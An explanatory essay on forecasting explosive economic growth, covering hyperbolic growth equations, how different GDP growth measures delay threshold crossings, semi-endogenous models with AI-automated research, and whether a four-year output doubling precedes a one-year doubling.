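Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay that Ege Erdil wrote for a forecasting contest, estimates how much faster the new path might be. Erdil reasons that if all of history had run a thousand times faster, every growth rate would have been a thousand times higher, but a doubling of output would still have multiplied the growth rate by the same factor, so only s would differ and B would be unchanged. He therefore assumes that B is about 0.5 for AI, close to Roodman's estimate for human history, and estimates a new value of s.

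He estimates s from the AI industry's figures for 2021 and 2022, when annual revenue rose from about $50 billion to $60 billion and investment was about $100 billion. As shares of GWP, investment of 0.001 produced a 0.0001 increase in annual output. The hyperbolic equation then gives s = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5, or about 3. Roodman's fit to human history gives about 0.05 in the same units, so the AI curve is about 60 times faster.

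Erdil then supposes that AI able to replace human workers arrives suddenly and that the world devotes its entire output to improving it. The asymptote is 1 / (0.5 × 3) years away, or eight months, and output first doubles after about 70 days. The continuous growth rate on the new curve is 300% from the first day, whereas an economy that doubles every year has a continuous rate of 69%. Growth therefore jumps past 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% at once. The gap formula, which gives 13.4 years between 10% and 30% when B = 0.5, doesn't apply here because the economy leaves the old curve before reaching 10% and joins the new one far above 30%.

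The estimate of s is fragile because it rests on one year's rise in revenue and extrapolates from an industry that invested a thousandth of world output to one that absorbs all of it. It is also very sensitive to what counts as investment. Erdil puts spending on training large models at $1–10 billion in 2021. Using $10 billion instead of $100 billion, with the same rise in revenue, would raise s from 3 to about 100.

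He also doubts that the world could usefully devote more than 10–20% of its output to improving AI, because the prices of chips and other inputs would rise. Starting from 10% lengthens the eight months to about two years. Even so, s would have to be many times smaller to restore the old gaps.

A sudden switch is the extreme case. AI might instead take over tasks gradually, and in Erdil's simulations of that case growth is typically 30–70% in the year before the asymptote. The hyperbolic equation can represent a gradual switch by letting s rise over time. If s grows at a continuous rate a, then dg/dt = B · g² + a · g, and the gap becomes

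gap = (1/a) × ln[ g2 (B · g1 + a) / (g1 (B · g2 + a)) ].

With B = 0.55, growth takes 12.1 years to rise from 10% to 30% if s is constant, 6.5 years if s doubles every ten years and 2.3 years if it doubles every two. A 60-fold rise in s is about six doublings, so the whole switch would take about twelve years at one doubling every two years. Even a switch that slow would cut the time between 10% and 30% growth by about four-fifths.

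## Measuring the crossing: one-year growth, annualised quarters and completed doublings

The dates calculated so far for a hyperbolic path are when the instantaneous growth rate passes each threshold. Nobody can observe that rate directly. Statistical offices compare an economy's total output over a quarter or a year with an earlier total, so every published growth rate covers a window of time. When growth is accelerating, it is slower early in the window than at the end, so the published rate is lower than the current rate and reaches each threshold later.

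### Why the delay is about half the window

Over any period, the logarithm of output rises by the average continuous growth rate times the length of the period. If the growth rate rises linearly, its average over a period equals its value at the midpoint. The average rate over the last twelve months is then the growth rate of six months ago, and the average over the last ten years is the rate of five years ago.

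On a hyperbolic path the growth rate curves upward, which makes the average slightly higher than the midpoint value and the delay slightly shorter than half the window. The solution that Roodman gives for the hyperbolic equation allows an exact calculation. With T years left to the asymptote, output is proportional to T^(−1/B). A year earlier there were T + 1 years left, so output has since grown by a factor of ((T + 1)/T)^(1/B). Setting this factor equal to 1 + r and solving for T gives

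T = 1 / ((1 + r)^B − 1).

With B = 0.55, growth over the preceding year reaches 30% when 6.4 years remain. The instantaneous rate passes the same threshold when 6.9 years remain, just under six months earlier.

Forecasters sometimes use much longer windows. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is December 2052. On the path with B = 0.55, the ten-year average reaches 6% about 4.7 years after the instantaneous rate does, and by then output is growing by 7% a year. Someone who expects growth to pass 6% at the start of 2048 should therefore answer with a date in the second half of 2052.

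The half-window rule assumes that growth accelerates gradually. After a sudden jump, the delay depends on how far the new rate exceeds the threshold. If growth jumped from 3% to 30%, the ten-year average would pass 6% in about fifteen months, but if it jumped to only 6.5%, the average would take more than eight years.

### Five ways to measure a year's growth

The table compares five measures on the hyperbolic path with B = 0.55. The third column gives the delay between the instantaneous rate passing 30% and the earliest moment the measure can show it. The last column gives each measure's value at the end of the year in which calendar-year growth is exactly 30%.

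| Measure | What it compares | Delay at the 30% threshold | Value at the end of the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at an instant | – | none | 35.6% |
| Annualised quarter | One quarter with the quarter before, compounded over four quarters | 3 months | 33.9% |
| Growth over twelve months | Output now with output exactly a year ago | 6 months | 32.5% |
| Fourth quarter on fourth quarter (Q4/Q4) | The last quarter of the year with the last quarter of the previous year | 7 months | 31.8% |
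| Calendar-year average | The total for the year with the total for the previous year | 11 months | 30.0% |

Econbrowser's *Annual, Annualized, q4/q4 Growth Rates* (2018) notes that measures of growth can differ substantially when output is growing or shrinking very fast, and that none of them is the "right" one. The differences are small at ordinary growth rates, but they can still determine whether an economy has passed a threshold. For example, the US administration had predicted 3% growth for 2018. According to EconoFact's *How Fast Did the Economy Grow Last Year?* (2019), early figures showed 3.1% on the Q4/Q4 measure and 2.9% on the calendar-year measure.

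The calendar-year average has the longest delay because it draws on two years of growth. EconoFact breaks the average down into quarterly growth rates. The first quarter of the current year has the largest weight, 4/16, and the weights fall on either side to 1/16 for the second quarter of the previous year and the last quarter of the current year. The figure for 2018 is therefore centred on 1 January 2018.

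In EconoFact's example, output is 100 in each of the first three quarters of 2017, rises to 104 in the fourth, and stays there throughout 2018. Q4/Q4 growth for 2018 is therefore zero, but calendar-year growth is 3%.

The same thing happened in reverse during the financial crisis. US output fell steeply in the last quarter of 2008, started to recover in mid-2009 and ended that year 0.2% higher than it began. But calendar-year growth for 2009 was −2.5%, because the year started so far below the 2008 average. FRED Blog's *How much did the US economy grow last year?* (2024) points out that the crisis appears in 2008 on the Q4/Q4 measure and in 2009 on the calendar-year measure. It recommends Q4/Q4 for studying timing and the calendar-year measure for studying the level of production. *Which Growth Rate?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2014) prefers Q4/Q4 because it depends only on growth during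 the current year. US growth in 2013 was 3.1% on the Q4/Q4 measure and 2.2% on the calendar-year measure.

Q4/Q4 growth is better for dating when growth passes 30%, but it is rarely available for world output. The IMF and the World Bank calculate world growth from calendar-year figures, and many countries publish output only once a year. A GWP milestone will therefore usually depend on calendar-year growth, the slowest of the five measures. The delay can also be longer than the table suggests, because calendar-year growth is measured only once every twelve months. The first year to qualify ends between 11 and 23 months after the instantaneous rate passes 30%.

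### An annualised rate of 33.4% in a year of falling output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figures for US output, reports quarterly growth at an annual rate. It divides output in one quarter by output in the quarter before, raises the result to the fourth power and subtracts 1. For example, output rose by 0.99% between the third and fourth quarters of 2003, which is an annual rate of 4.0%. This makes quarters easy to compare with years, but a rise of only 6.8% in a single quarter is enough for the annual rate to reach 30%.

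That happened in the US in 2020. Output fell by 9.0% in the second quarter, an annual rate of −31.4%, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. As businesses reopened in the third quarter, it rose by 7.5%, an annual rate of 33.4%, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). Output was still 3.4% lower than in the last quarter of 2019.

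An annualised fall of 31.4% followed by an annualised rise of 33.4% leaves output below where it started, because the rise starts from a lower level. Output fell to 91% of its first-quarter level and then grew by 7.5%, which brought it back to only about 98%.

Output fell over each of the longer windows. In the third quarter of 2020 it was 2.8% lower than a year earlier, according to EconoFact's *Is there a single value of GDP growth* (2021). For the full year, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits* (2021) reports a fall of 2.4% on the Q4/Q4 measure and 3.5% on the calendar-year measure. Growth slowed from an annual rate of 33.4% in the third quarter to 4.3% in the fourth.

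BEA avoids annual rates where they are likely to mislead. It uses quarterly rates for corporate profits, which swing widely, and monthly rates for personal income, because annualising would exaggerate month-to-month changes.

Growth measured over a longer window takes longer to register a crossing, but a one-off event is less likely to push it over a threshold. In an economy that otherwise grows by 3% a year, a single 6% rise in output is enough to bring annualised growth for that quarter to 30%. Reaching 30% over twelve months takes a one-off rise of 26%, and doubling in four years takes one of 78%. A milestone that uses "30% growth" in the ordinary sense should therefore specify a full year.

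The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that real gross world product will not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any single year by 1 January 2043. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* give him an 84% chance. Neither a strong quarter nor a partial recovery from a slump would be enough for him to lose. But using yearly totals also makes the effective deadline almost a year earlier. The last year that can count is 2042, and comparing its total with the 2041 total measures growth centred on 1 January 2042. On the path with B = 0.55, the instantaneous rate would have to pass 30% by about the middle of January 2042 for Caplan to lose. If it passed 30% in April, he would win even though the economy had spent most of 2042 growing at more than 30% a year.

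### The window at the start of a forecast

Projecting a hyperbolic path from today's growth rate also requires choosing a window for measuring that rate, and this choice can affect the crossing date more than the choice of how to measure the crossing. With B = 0.55, a curve that starts from 2025's growth of 3.5% passes 30% in 2071, and one that starts from the 3.1% forecast for 2026 passes it in 2079. An ordinary year-to-year fluctuation therefore moves the date by eight years, while the choice among the five measures moves it by less than one year.

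A longer average removes most of this noise but reflects growth from further in the past. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adjusts the model to start from slower growth than it predicts for 2020. Starting from 3.5%, the average over the previous twenty years, moves the median date for the first year of 30% growth from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, which is closer to recent growth in the richest countries, moves it to about 2110 or later. Davidson doesn't claim the adjusted versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

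### Three doubling times

"The economy is doubling every four years" can mean that it would double in four years at the current growth rate, that it will double over the next four years, or that it has doubled over the last four. All three are true at once when the growth rate is constant, but on a hyperbolic path they become true at different times.

Output is proportional to T^(−1/B), so it doubles whenever the time left to the asymptote shrinks by a factor of 2^B. With B = 0.55 this factor is 1.46, and each doubling uses up 32% of the time that was left when it began. Since T = 1/(B · g), the three doubling times are:

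- at the current rate: ln 2 / g
- from now until output has actually doubled: (1 − 2^(−B)) / (B · g)
- from when output was half its present level until now: (2^B − 1) / (B · g)

The formulas agree only as B approaches zero, when growth becomes exponential. Output growing at a constant 18.9% a year doubles in four years. If output is currently growing at that rate but B = 0.55, the next doubling takes 3.3 years and the previous one took 4.9 years.

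Setting the last formula equal to n gives the date when an n-year doubling is completed, which is n / (2^B − 1) years before the asymptote. This is the version we can check against data. For example, AI Impacts looked back from each date in a series of GWP estimates to see how long output had taken to double.

The table shows when each reading of "doubling every four years" first becomes true.

| Reading | Years before the asymptote (B = 0.55) | Growth at that instant, as an annual rate |
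|---|---|---|
| Output will double over the next four years | 12.6 | 15.5% |
| Output would double in four years at the current rate | 10.5 | 18.9% |
| Output has doubled over the last four years | 8.6 | 23.5% |

The first and last rows are exactly four years apart because they describe the start and end of the same doubling. The constant-rate reading falls near the middle, so waiting for the completed doubling delays the milestone by 1.9 years compared with that reading.

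This affects the Metaculus question on whether world output will double within a four-year period before 2050. The doubling has to be complete by the end of 2049. With B = 0.55, growth must therefore pass 15.5% by the end of 2045 and 18.9% by early 2048. A forecaster who expects growth to pass 18.9% in 2049 should answer no.

Li and colleagues distinguish the same meanings of doubling time for self-improving AI software. In their example, a constant-rate doubling time of 4.5 months means the next doubling takes 3.94 months. The last formula above gives 5.2 months for the previous doubling, provided the software was already on the same path.

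"Doubling in 4.5 months" can also be read as adding 100% of the current level every 4.5 months without compounding. In that case g is 1/4.5, or 22% a month instead of 15.4%, and the asymptote is 11.5 months away instead of 16.7.

These figures assume smooth progress. Li and colleagues also consider improvements that arrive one at a time, at random intervals, with the average growth rate of the logarithm held at the same starting value. If each improvement makes the software 1% better, the first doubling takes 3.97 months on average, almost the same as on the smooth path. The average is 4.36 months if each improvement makes the software 10% better, 4.5 months if each doubles its capability, and about 15 months if each makes it ten times better. The last figure is much higher because the software stays at its starting level until the first improvement arrives, which then takes it far past a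 doubling. With steps that large, the constant-rate doubling time is a poor estimate of the wait for an actual doubling.

### The order of the crossings

The next table lists one-year growth rates and completed doublings in the order a hyperbolic path reaches them. One column uses B = 1, which is close to Kremer's estimate from population data.

| Milestone | Years before the asymptote, B = 0.55 | Years before the asymptote, B = 1 | Growth over the year just ended, B = 0.55 |
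|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth over a year | 18.6 | 10.0 | 10% |
| Eight-year doubling | 17.2 | 8.0 | 10.8% |
| 20% growth over a year | 9.5 | 5.0 | 20% |
| Four-year doubling | 8.6 | 4.0 | 22.1% |
| 30% growth over a year | 6.4 | 3.3 | 30% |
| Two-year doubling | 4.3 | 2.0 | 46.1% |
| One-year doubling | 2.2 | 1.0 | 100% |

At constant growth, output that doubles in four years grows by 18.9% a year. On the path with B = 0.55, growth in the four years of the first four-year doubling is 16.2%, 17.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. The compound average is also 18.9%, but annual growth passed that rate well before the doubling was complete and had reached 22.1% by the end.

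The difference is large enough to reverse the order of some milestones. At a constant growth rate, an eight-year doubling (9.1% a year) is an easier threshold than 10% growth, and a four-year doubling is easier than 20% growth. On the hyperbolic path, each doubling is completed after growth has already reached the corresponding rate. Someone using a four-year doubling as an early warning of 20% growth would get the warning almost a year after growth reached 20%.

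This result doesn't depend on the exact value of B. The four-year doubling comes after 20% growth whenever B is above about 0.2, and the eight-year doubling comes after 10% growth whenever B is above about 0.31. Roodman's four fits range from 0.43 to 0.63. For the four-year doubling to come after 30% growth as well, B would have to be above about 1.7, much higher than his or Kremer's estimates.

Using calendar-year totals makes every milestone in the table about half a year later, because each total describes output around the middle of its year. The order stays the same, but with only one figure a year, milestones less than a year apart can first appear in the same annual release. On the path with B = 0.55, 20% growth and the four-year doubling are about ten months apart by either method. They would first appear in the same release only if both fell between the same two year-ends; otherwise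 the doubling would appear in the next year's figures.

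## Time between thresholds in semi-endogenous growth models

On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy. Most economists who model technology also include the supply of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas, which rises as people use up the easy ones. They call these models semi-endogenous because growth comes partly from inside the model and partly from research input that can grow independently. Depending on the relative strength of these forces, growth may take less time to rise from 20% to 30% than from 10% to 20%, may take more time, or may never reach 30%.

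### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard version in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, so the left side is the speed at which technology improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents by their usual nicknames. The exponent λ measures "stepping on toes": twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number speeds up progress by 62%. The exponent β measures "fishing out", the tendency for later ideas to be harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the continuous growth rate of technology:

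g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this growth rate halves every time technology doubles.

Davidson explains that in standard growth models, output per person grows at the same rate as technology in the long run. If population is constant, economic growth follows the same path as g, so the thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% apply directly to g.

### How the growth rate changes

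When several quantities are multiplied together, the growth rate of the product is the sum of their growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent. If research labour grows at a continuous rate n, then g itself grows at the rate λn − βg. This can be written as

dg/dt = g(a + b·g), where a = λn and b = −β.

The term a is the exogenous contribution, and b is the effect of technology's own growth. With human researchers, b is negative because each advance makes the next one harder.

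AI can change the sign of b. If AI systems do all the research, labour is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, or L = C·A. Software that needs half as much computing power lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting C·A for L gives

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

The equation for dg/dt keeps its form, but a is now λ times the growth rate of computing power, and b = λ − β. Better software adds researchers but also uses up ideas, so b is positive if the first effect is stronger.

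The time needed for a small rise in the growth rate is dg / (g(a + b·g)). Adding up these times from g1 to g2 gives the threshold gap:

gap = (1/a) × ln[ g2(a + b·g1) / (g1(a + b·g2)) ]

This is the same formula as for a hyperbolic path whose overall pace, s, rises at rate a, except that b can now be zero or negative. The table shows the gaps in years when a = 0.35. If λ = 1, research input then grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year, which is implausible for human researchers but possible for AI systems if companies keep adding chips. The thresholds are also continuous rates, and output growing at a continuous 69.3% doubles in a year.

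| b | 10% to 20% | 20% to 30% | 30% to 69.3% | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Infinite at a finite date |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Rises without limit |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 14.0 | Levels off at 70% |
| −1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | never | Levels off at 35% |
| −3.3 | never | never | never | Levels off at 10.6% |

When b is positive, growth eventually becomes hyperbolic. Until the growth rate reaches a/b, though, the outside push, a, is larger than the feedback, b·g. With b = 0.39, that rate is 90% a year, so extra computing power causes most of the acceleration through every threshold in the table. If the outside push were only a tenth as strong, the feedback would exceed it once growth passed 9% a year.

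When b is zero, the growth rate rises exponentially and the time between two thresholds depends only on their ratio. Growth takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 20% to 40%. The value of a is 0.35 if the growth rate doubles every two years and 0.035 if it doubles every twenty. Output grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

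Feedback alone can also produce doubly exponential growth if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of technology. Ord suggests this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. He considers this a narrow possibility, since a little duplication of work or depletion of ideas would prevent it.

### Growth ceilings

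When b is negative, the growth rate approaches a ceiling of a/|b|, where the rising difficulty of new ideas cancels the growth in research input. The growth rate rises toward the ceiling along an S-shaped curve, increasing fastest when it is half the ceiling.

With a = 0.35 and b = −1, the ceiling is 35%. If the thresholds are continuous rates, growth takes 3.4 years to rise from 10% to 20% and 4.3 years to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas on a hyperbolic path the second step takes a third as long as the first. If the thresholds are annual rates, the two steps take 3.0 and 2.9 years, because 30% annual growth is only 26.2% continuous and so is further below the ceiling. On a hyperbolic path, switching from continuous to annual rates hardly changes the time either step takes.

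The time needed to reach a threshold close to the ceiling is also very sensitive to the assumptions. With a = 0.35 and b = −0.5, the ceiling is just above the rate at which output doubles every year, and growth takes 14 years to rise from 30% to that rate. If a is 0.346 instead, growth never reaches it.

The ceiling also equals the growth rate of research input multiplied by λ/β, which allows a rough check against history. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the number of US researchers grew a hundredfold over seven decades. That is 6.8% a year, while output per person in the leading economies grew by about 2% a year. If 2% was the ceiling, β is about 3.3 times λ. This is only approximate because American growth also drew on foreign research and may not have been at its ceiling.

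The last row of the table uses this ratio. Even when research input grows at a continuous rate of 35%, economic growth levels off at 10.6%, or 11.2% as an annual rate, so it eventually passes 10% but never comes close to 20%. A ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30% annual growth would require research input to keep growing by about 37%, 80% or 140% a year. Anyone who expects 30% growth from more research alone is therefore assuming either an expansion of research on that scale or a change in the sign of b.

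If research input stops growing, a is zero and the ceiling falls to zero. The reciprocal of the growth rate then rises by β every year, which is hyperbolic growth in reverse. With λ = 1 and β = 3.3, growth falls from 2% to 1% in about fifteen years. Davidson considers this kind of stagnation highly plausible because slower population growth will probably slow growth in the number of researchers.

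### How long the next step takes

The next table compares four ways for growth to rise from 10% to 20% in ten years. The thresholds are again continuous rates, and the gaps are in years.

| How the growth rate rises | 3% to 10% | 10% to 20% | 20% to 30% | 30% to 69.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolically (b = 0.5, a = 0) | 46.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Exponentially | 17.4 | 10 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearly | 7.0 | 10 | 10 | 39.3 |
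| Towards a ceiling of 35% | 12.1 | 10 | 12.5 | never |

If all we know is that growth took ten years to rise from 10% to 20%, it could reach 30% anywhere from three to more than twelve years later. The range for reaching a one-year doubling is far wider. For thresholds stated as annual rates, going from 20% to 30% takes 3.3, 5.6, 9.2 and 9.5 years respectively.

The hyperbolic path is the fastest once growth passes 20% but by far the slowest before growth reaches 10%. If it takes a decade to go from 10% to 20%, it needs almost 47 years to rise from 3% to 10%. Someone who expects growth to leave its present level soon and then take a decade to go from 10% to 20% is therefore probably not imagining a hyperbolic path.

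The linear case shows why we shouldn't infer too much from a few years of acceleration. Ord gives the example of an AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is super-exponential, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the capability never becomes infinite. Many economic models would nonetheless treat the growth as hyperbolic.

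Ord goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a process will reach an asymptote, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Early data can still help to estimate when the next threshold will be reached, as the differences in the table show, but only if the feedback doesn't change before then.

### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus shows how the growth rate can rise exponentially even if ideas get no easier to find. In his model, computers and software replace labour, technology raises the effectiveness of capital at a constant rate, h, and capital receives a growing share of income. As that share approaches 100%, output becomes proportional to the quantity of capital multiplied by its effectiveness.

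The economy reinvests a fixed share of its output. If h is 10%, each unit of capital produces 10% more every year and so pays for 10% more new capital. The growth rate of the capital stock therefore rises by 10% a year (10% of itself, not ten percentage points). Total growth is the sum of this rising rate and the constant improvement in effectiveness:

g = h + k · e^(h·t)

Here k is the growth rate of the capital stock at the start, and t is the number of years since then. With h = 10%, the part of the growth rate above 10% doubles every 6.9 years. The growth rate therefore takes 6.9 years to rise from 30% to 50% and another 6.9 years to reach 90%. If the whole growth rate were rising by 10% a year, the rise from 30% to 50% would take only 5.1 years.

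The formula describes only the late stage of Nordhaus's simulation, because capital's share of income is still about 80% when growth passes 20%. Growth eventually exceeds every limit but is finite at every date, so what he calls a Singularity has no vertical asymptote.

Whether growth passes the thresholds depends on how easily capital replaces labour. If the elasticity of substitution were exactly 1, instead of the 1.25 in the simulation, capital's share would stay constant and growth would settle at a fixed rate. With a constant workforce, a capital share of 40% and the same 10% annual improvement, that rate is 6.7%, too low to reach any of the thresholds. With an elasticity below 1, growth in output per person would gradually fall to zero. Nordhaus reviews the evidence for the whole economy and finds an elasticity close to 1, which the data can't reliably distinguish from exactly 1. This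 evidence is therefore compatible both with an economy that passes every threshold and with one that never reaches 10%.

### Delays in the feedback loop

In the equations so far, an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design an AI system, train it and put it to work before the system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

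If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite. For example, the equation dA/dt = A² gives hyperbolic growth when feedback is immediate. If A instead rises by A² once per round, and every round takes equally long, growth is doubly exponential, with no vertical asymptote.

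An asymptote requires rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If the rounds instead shortened to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first round's length, and so on, there would be no asymptote, because those lengths add up to infinity.

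Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Companies can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and new chipmaking technology takes decades. If each round improves AI by the same proportion and the rounds stop getting shorter, growth levels off at a new, much faster exponential rate. The speed of the loop therefore sets another ceiling on growth. The same reasoning applies to an economy. If each round of investment raised output by half and could never take less than two years, growth could never exceed 22.5% a year, which is above the 20% threshold but below the 30% threshold.

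Any fixed delay, D, removes the asymptote from Li and colleagues' model. The size of the automated workforce depends on the software of a time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on current software. They calculate that, in the long run, the logarithm of A grows exponentially at the rate ln(λ/β) / D, provided λ is greater than β. The growth rate then also rises exponentially even though b is positive, as it does when b is zero.

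With λ/β = 1.386, the growth rate eventually doubles every 6.4 months if the delay is three months, and about every 25 months if the delay is a year.

A short delay removes the asymptote but has a fairly small effect at the growth rates in most economic forecasts. Suppose technology is growing at a continuous 30% a year. A three-month delay makes the automated workforce about 7% smaller than with immediate feedback. With λ = 1.40, that lowers the growth rate at a given level of technology by about a tenth. A one-year delay lowers it by about a third. A three-month delay therefore shifts the date of 30% growth only modestly, but a delay of several years would substantially lengthen the gaps between thresholds.

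### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have recently estimated λ and β for AI software to find out whether automated AI research would speed itself up. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's (2025) central estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values give b = 0.39, the exponent that Li and colleagues use. Each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

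Chan and colleagues start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. The gap formula also gives about 17 months, because with no growth in computing power, a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes nine-tenths of the time to the asymptote, which is 19 months away on their assumptions.

Progress accelerates if and only if the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21). Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

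The estimate of λ is odd because a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Jones's model doesn't allow λ above 1. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72 and b to 0.28. Progress still accelerates because the ratio is unchanged, but the gaps between thresholds are 40% longer because the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents.

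Chan and colleagues also describe several possible biases. The estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger computers, which would make the returns look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements after a model's initial training, which would make the returns look too low. The number of researchers is also hard to measure; Ho and Whitfill count distinct paper authors in each field.

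Limits on computing power could stop the acceleration. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't supply more chips. According to Ho and Whitfill, allowing for this cuts the returns to about a third of their value, which is below 1. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, b would be 1.40/3 − 1.01, or −0.54. The rate at which companies add chips would then limit how fast software can improve. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because researchers may find ways to learn more from small experiments.

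Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same equation with λ no higher than 1, but separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The slower of the two limits overall progress, because many copies of a weak model still can't do tasks that are too hard for it, and a highly capable model helps little if only a few copies can run.

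He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, and this happens in 49% of his simulations. If the lower of the two is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

The estimate of 1.07 is only just above that boundary, which affects how quickly progress accelerates as well as whether it does. If β is about 1, returns of 1.07 give b of about 0.07. Starting again from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would take about seven years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months. A difference well within the range of current estimates therefore makes the gap about five times as long.

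### Why software growth is not economic growth

A tenfold acceleration in software progress would not raise GWP growth from 3% to 30%. Software efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months already grows more than sixfold a year, an annual growth rate of over 500%. If the thresholds applied to software, AI would already have passed all of them, yet GWP is still growing at about 3%.

Computing has progressed rapidly for decades with little effect on total growth. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. US multifactor productivity growth, the part of growth that more labour and capital don't explain, averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus explains that production also needs labour, energy and natural resources. If information is a poor substitute for them, further improvements in computing eventually make no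 difference to the economy.

The growth rate of AI capability also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no agreed way to choose between such scales. GWP, by contrast, measures the value of goods and services in inflation-adjusted money.

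Even very capable AI might take time to affect output. Chan and colleagues mention the time needed to run scientific experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. A forecaster can therefore use software estimates of λ and β to date thresholds for software progress, but needs values of a and b for the whole economy, including the industries that AI speeds up least, to date 30% GWP growth.

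## Whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He also predicts that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Growth would then pass through a phase between today's 25-year doublings and yearly ones. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a new technology slightly earlier, and that such a version of a transformative technology is still very useful.

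"Slow" here means smooth. A smooth takeoff could even arrive sooner than an abrupt one, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out.

Whether an economy passes the test depends on how its growth rate changes over time. If growth climbs from 3% to 100% a year over a decade, output will normally double over four years before it first doubles in one year. If growth jumps from 3% to 100% in one step, no four-year doubling comes first, even though both economies end up growing equally fast. An economy that settles at 25% growth completes a four-year doubling but never doubles in one year, so there is no one-year doubling to compare it with.

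### Before the one-year doubling starts, or before it ends

"Before the first one-year doubling" can mean before that year begins or before it ends. If it means before the year ends, almost any growing economy meets the condition. If output has doubled over the last year and also grew over the three years before that, it has more than doubled over the last four, so the four-year doubling was complete slightly earlier. The economy that jumps from 3% to 100% growth meets the condition, though nobody would call that a slow takeoff, because its four-year doubling is complete about seven weeks before its one-year doubling ends.

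The test is therefore informative only if it requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* states the test this way, and AI Impacts used the same reading in its historical check.

Forecasting questions are worded less carefully. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) keeps Christiano's ambiguous wording, and its forecasters gave it a 57% chance in April 2025. The companion question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), is whether the slower doubling will be complete before the faster one is, a condition that is met almost automatically. Its forecasters gave only 61% in September 2025. Either they allowed for the possibility that neither doubling happens in time, or they answered the more demanding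 question.

### The result on a hyperbolic path

On a hyperbolic path, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the one after it. If a doubling takes exactly one year, the doubling that ended just as it began took 2^B years. The four-year doubling is complete by then if this earlier doubling took four years or less:

2^B ≤ 4, so B ≤ 2.

The formula for completed doublings gives the same answer. An n-year doubling ends n / (2^B − 1) years before the asymptote. The one-year doubling starts a year before it ends, or 2^B / (2^B − 1) years before the asymptote. The four-year doubling therefore ends by the time the one-year doubling starts if 4 is at least 2^B.

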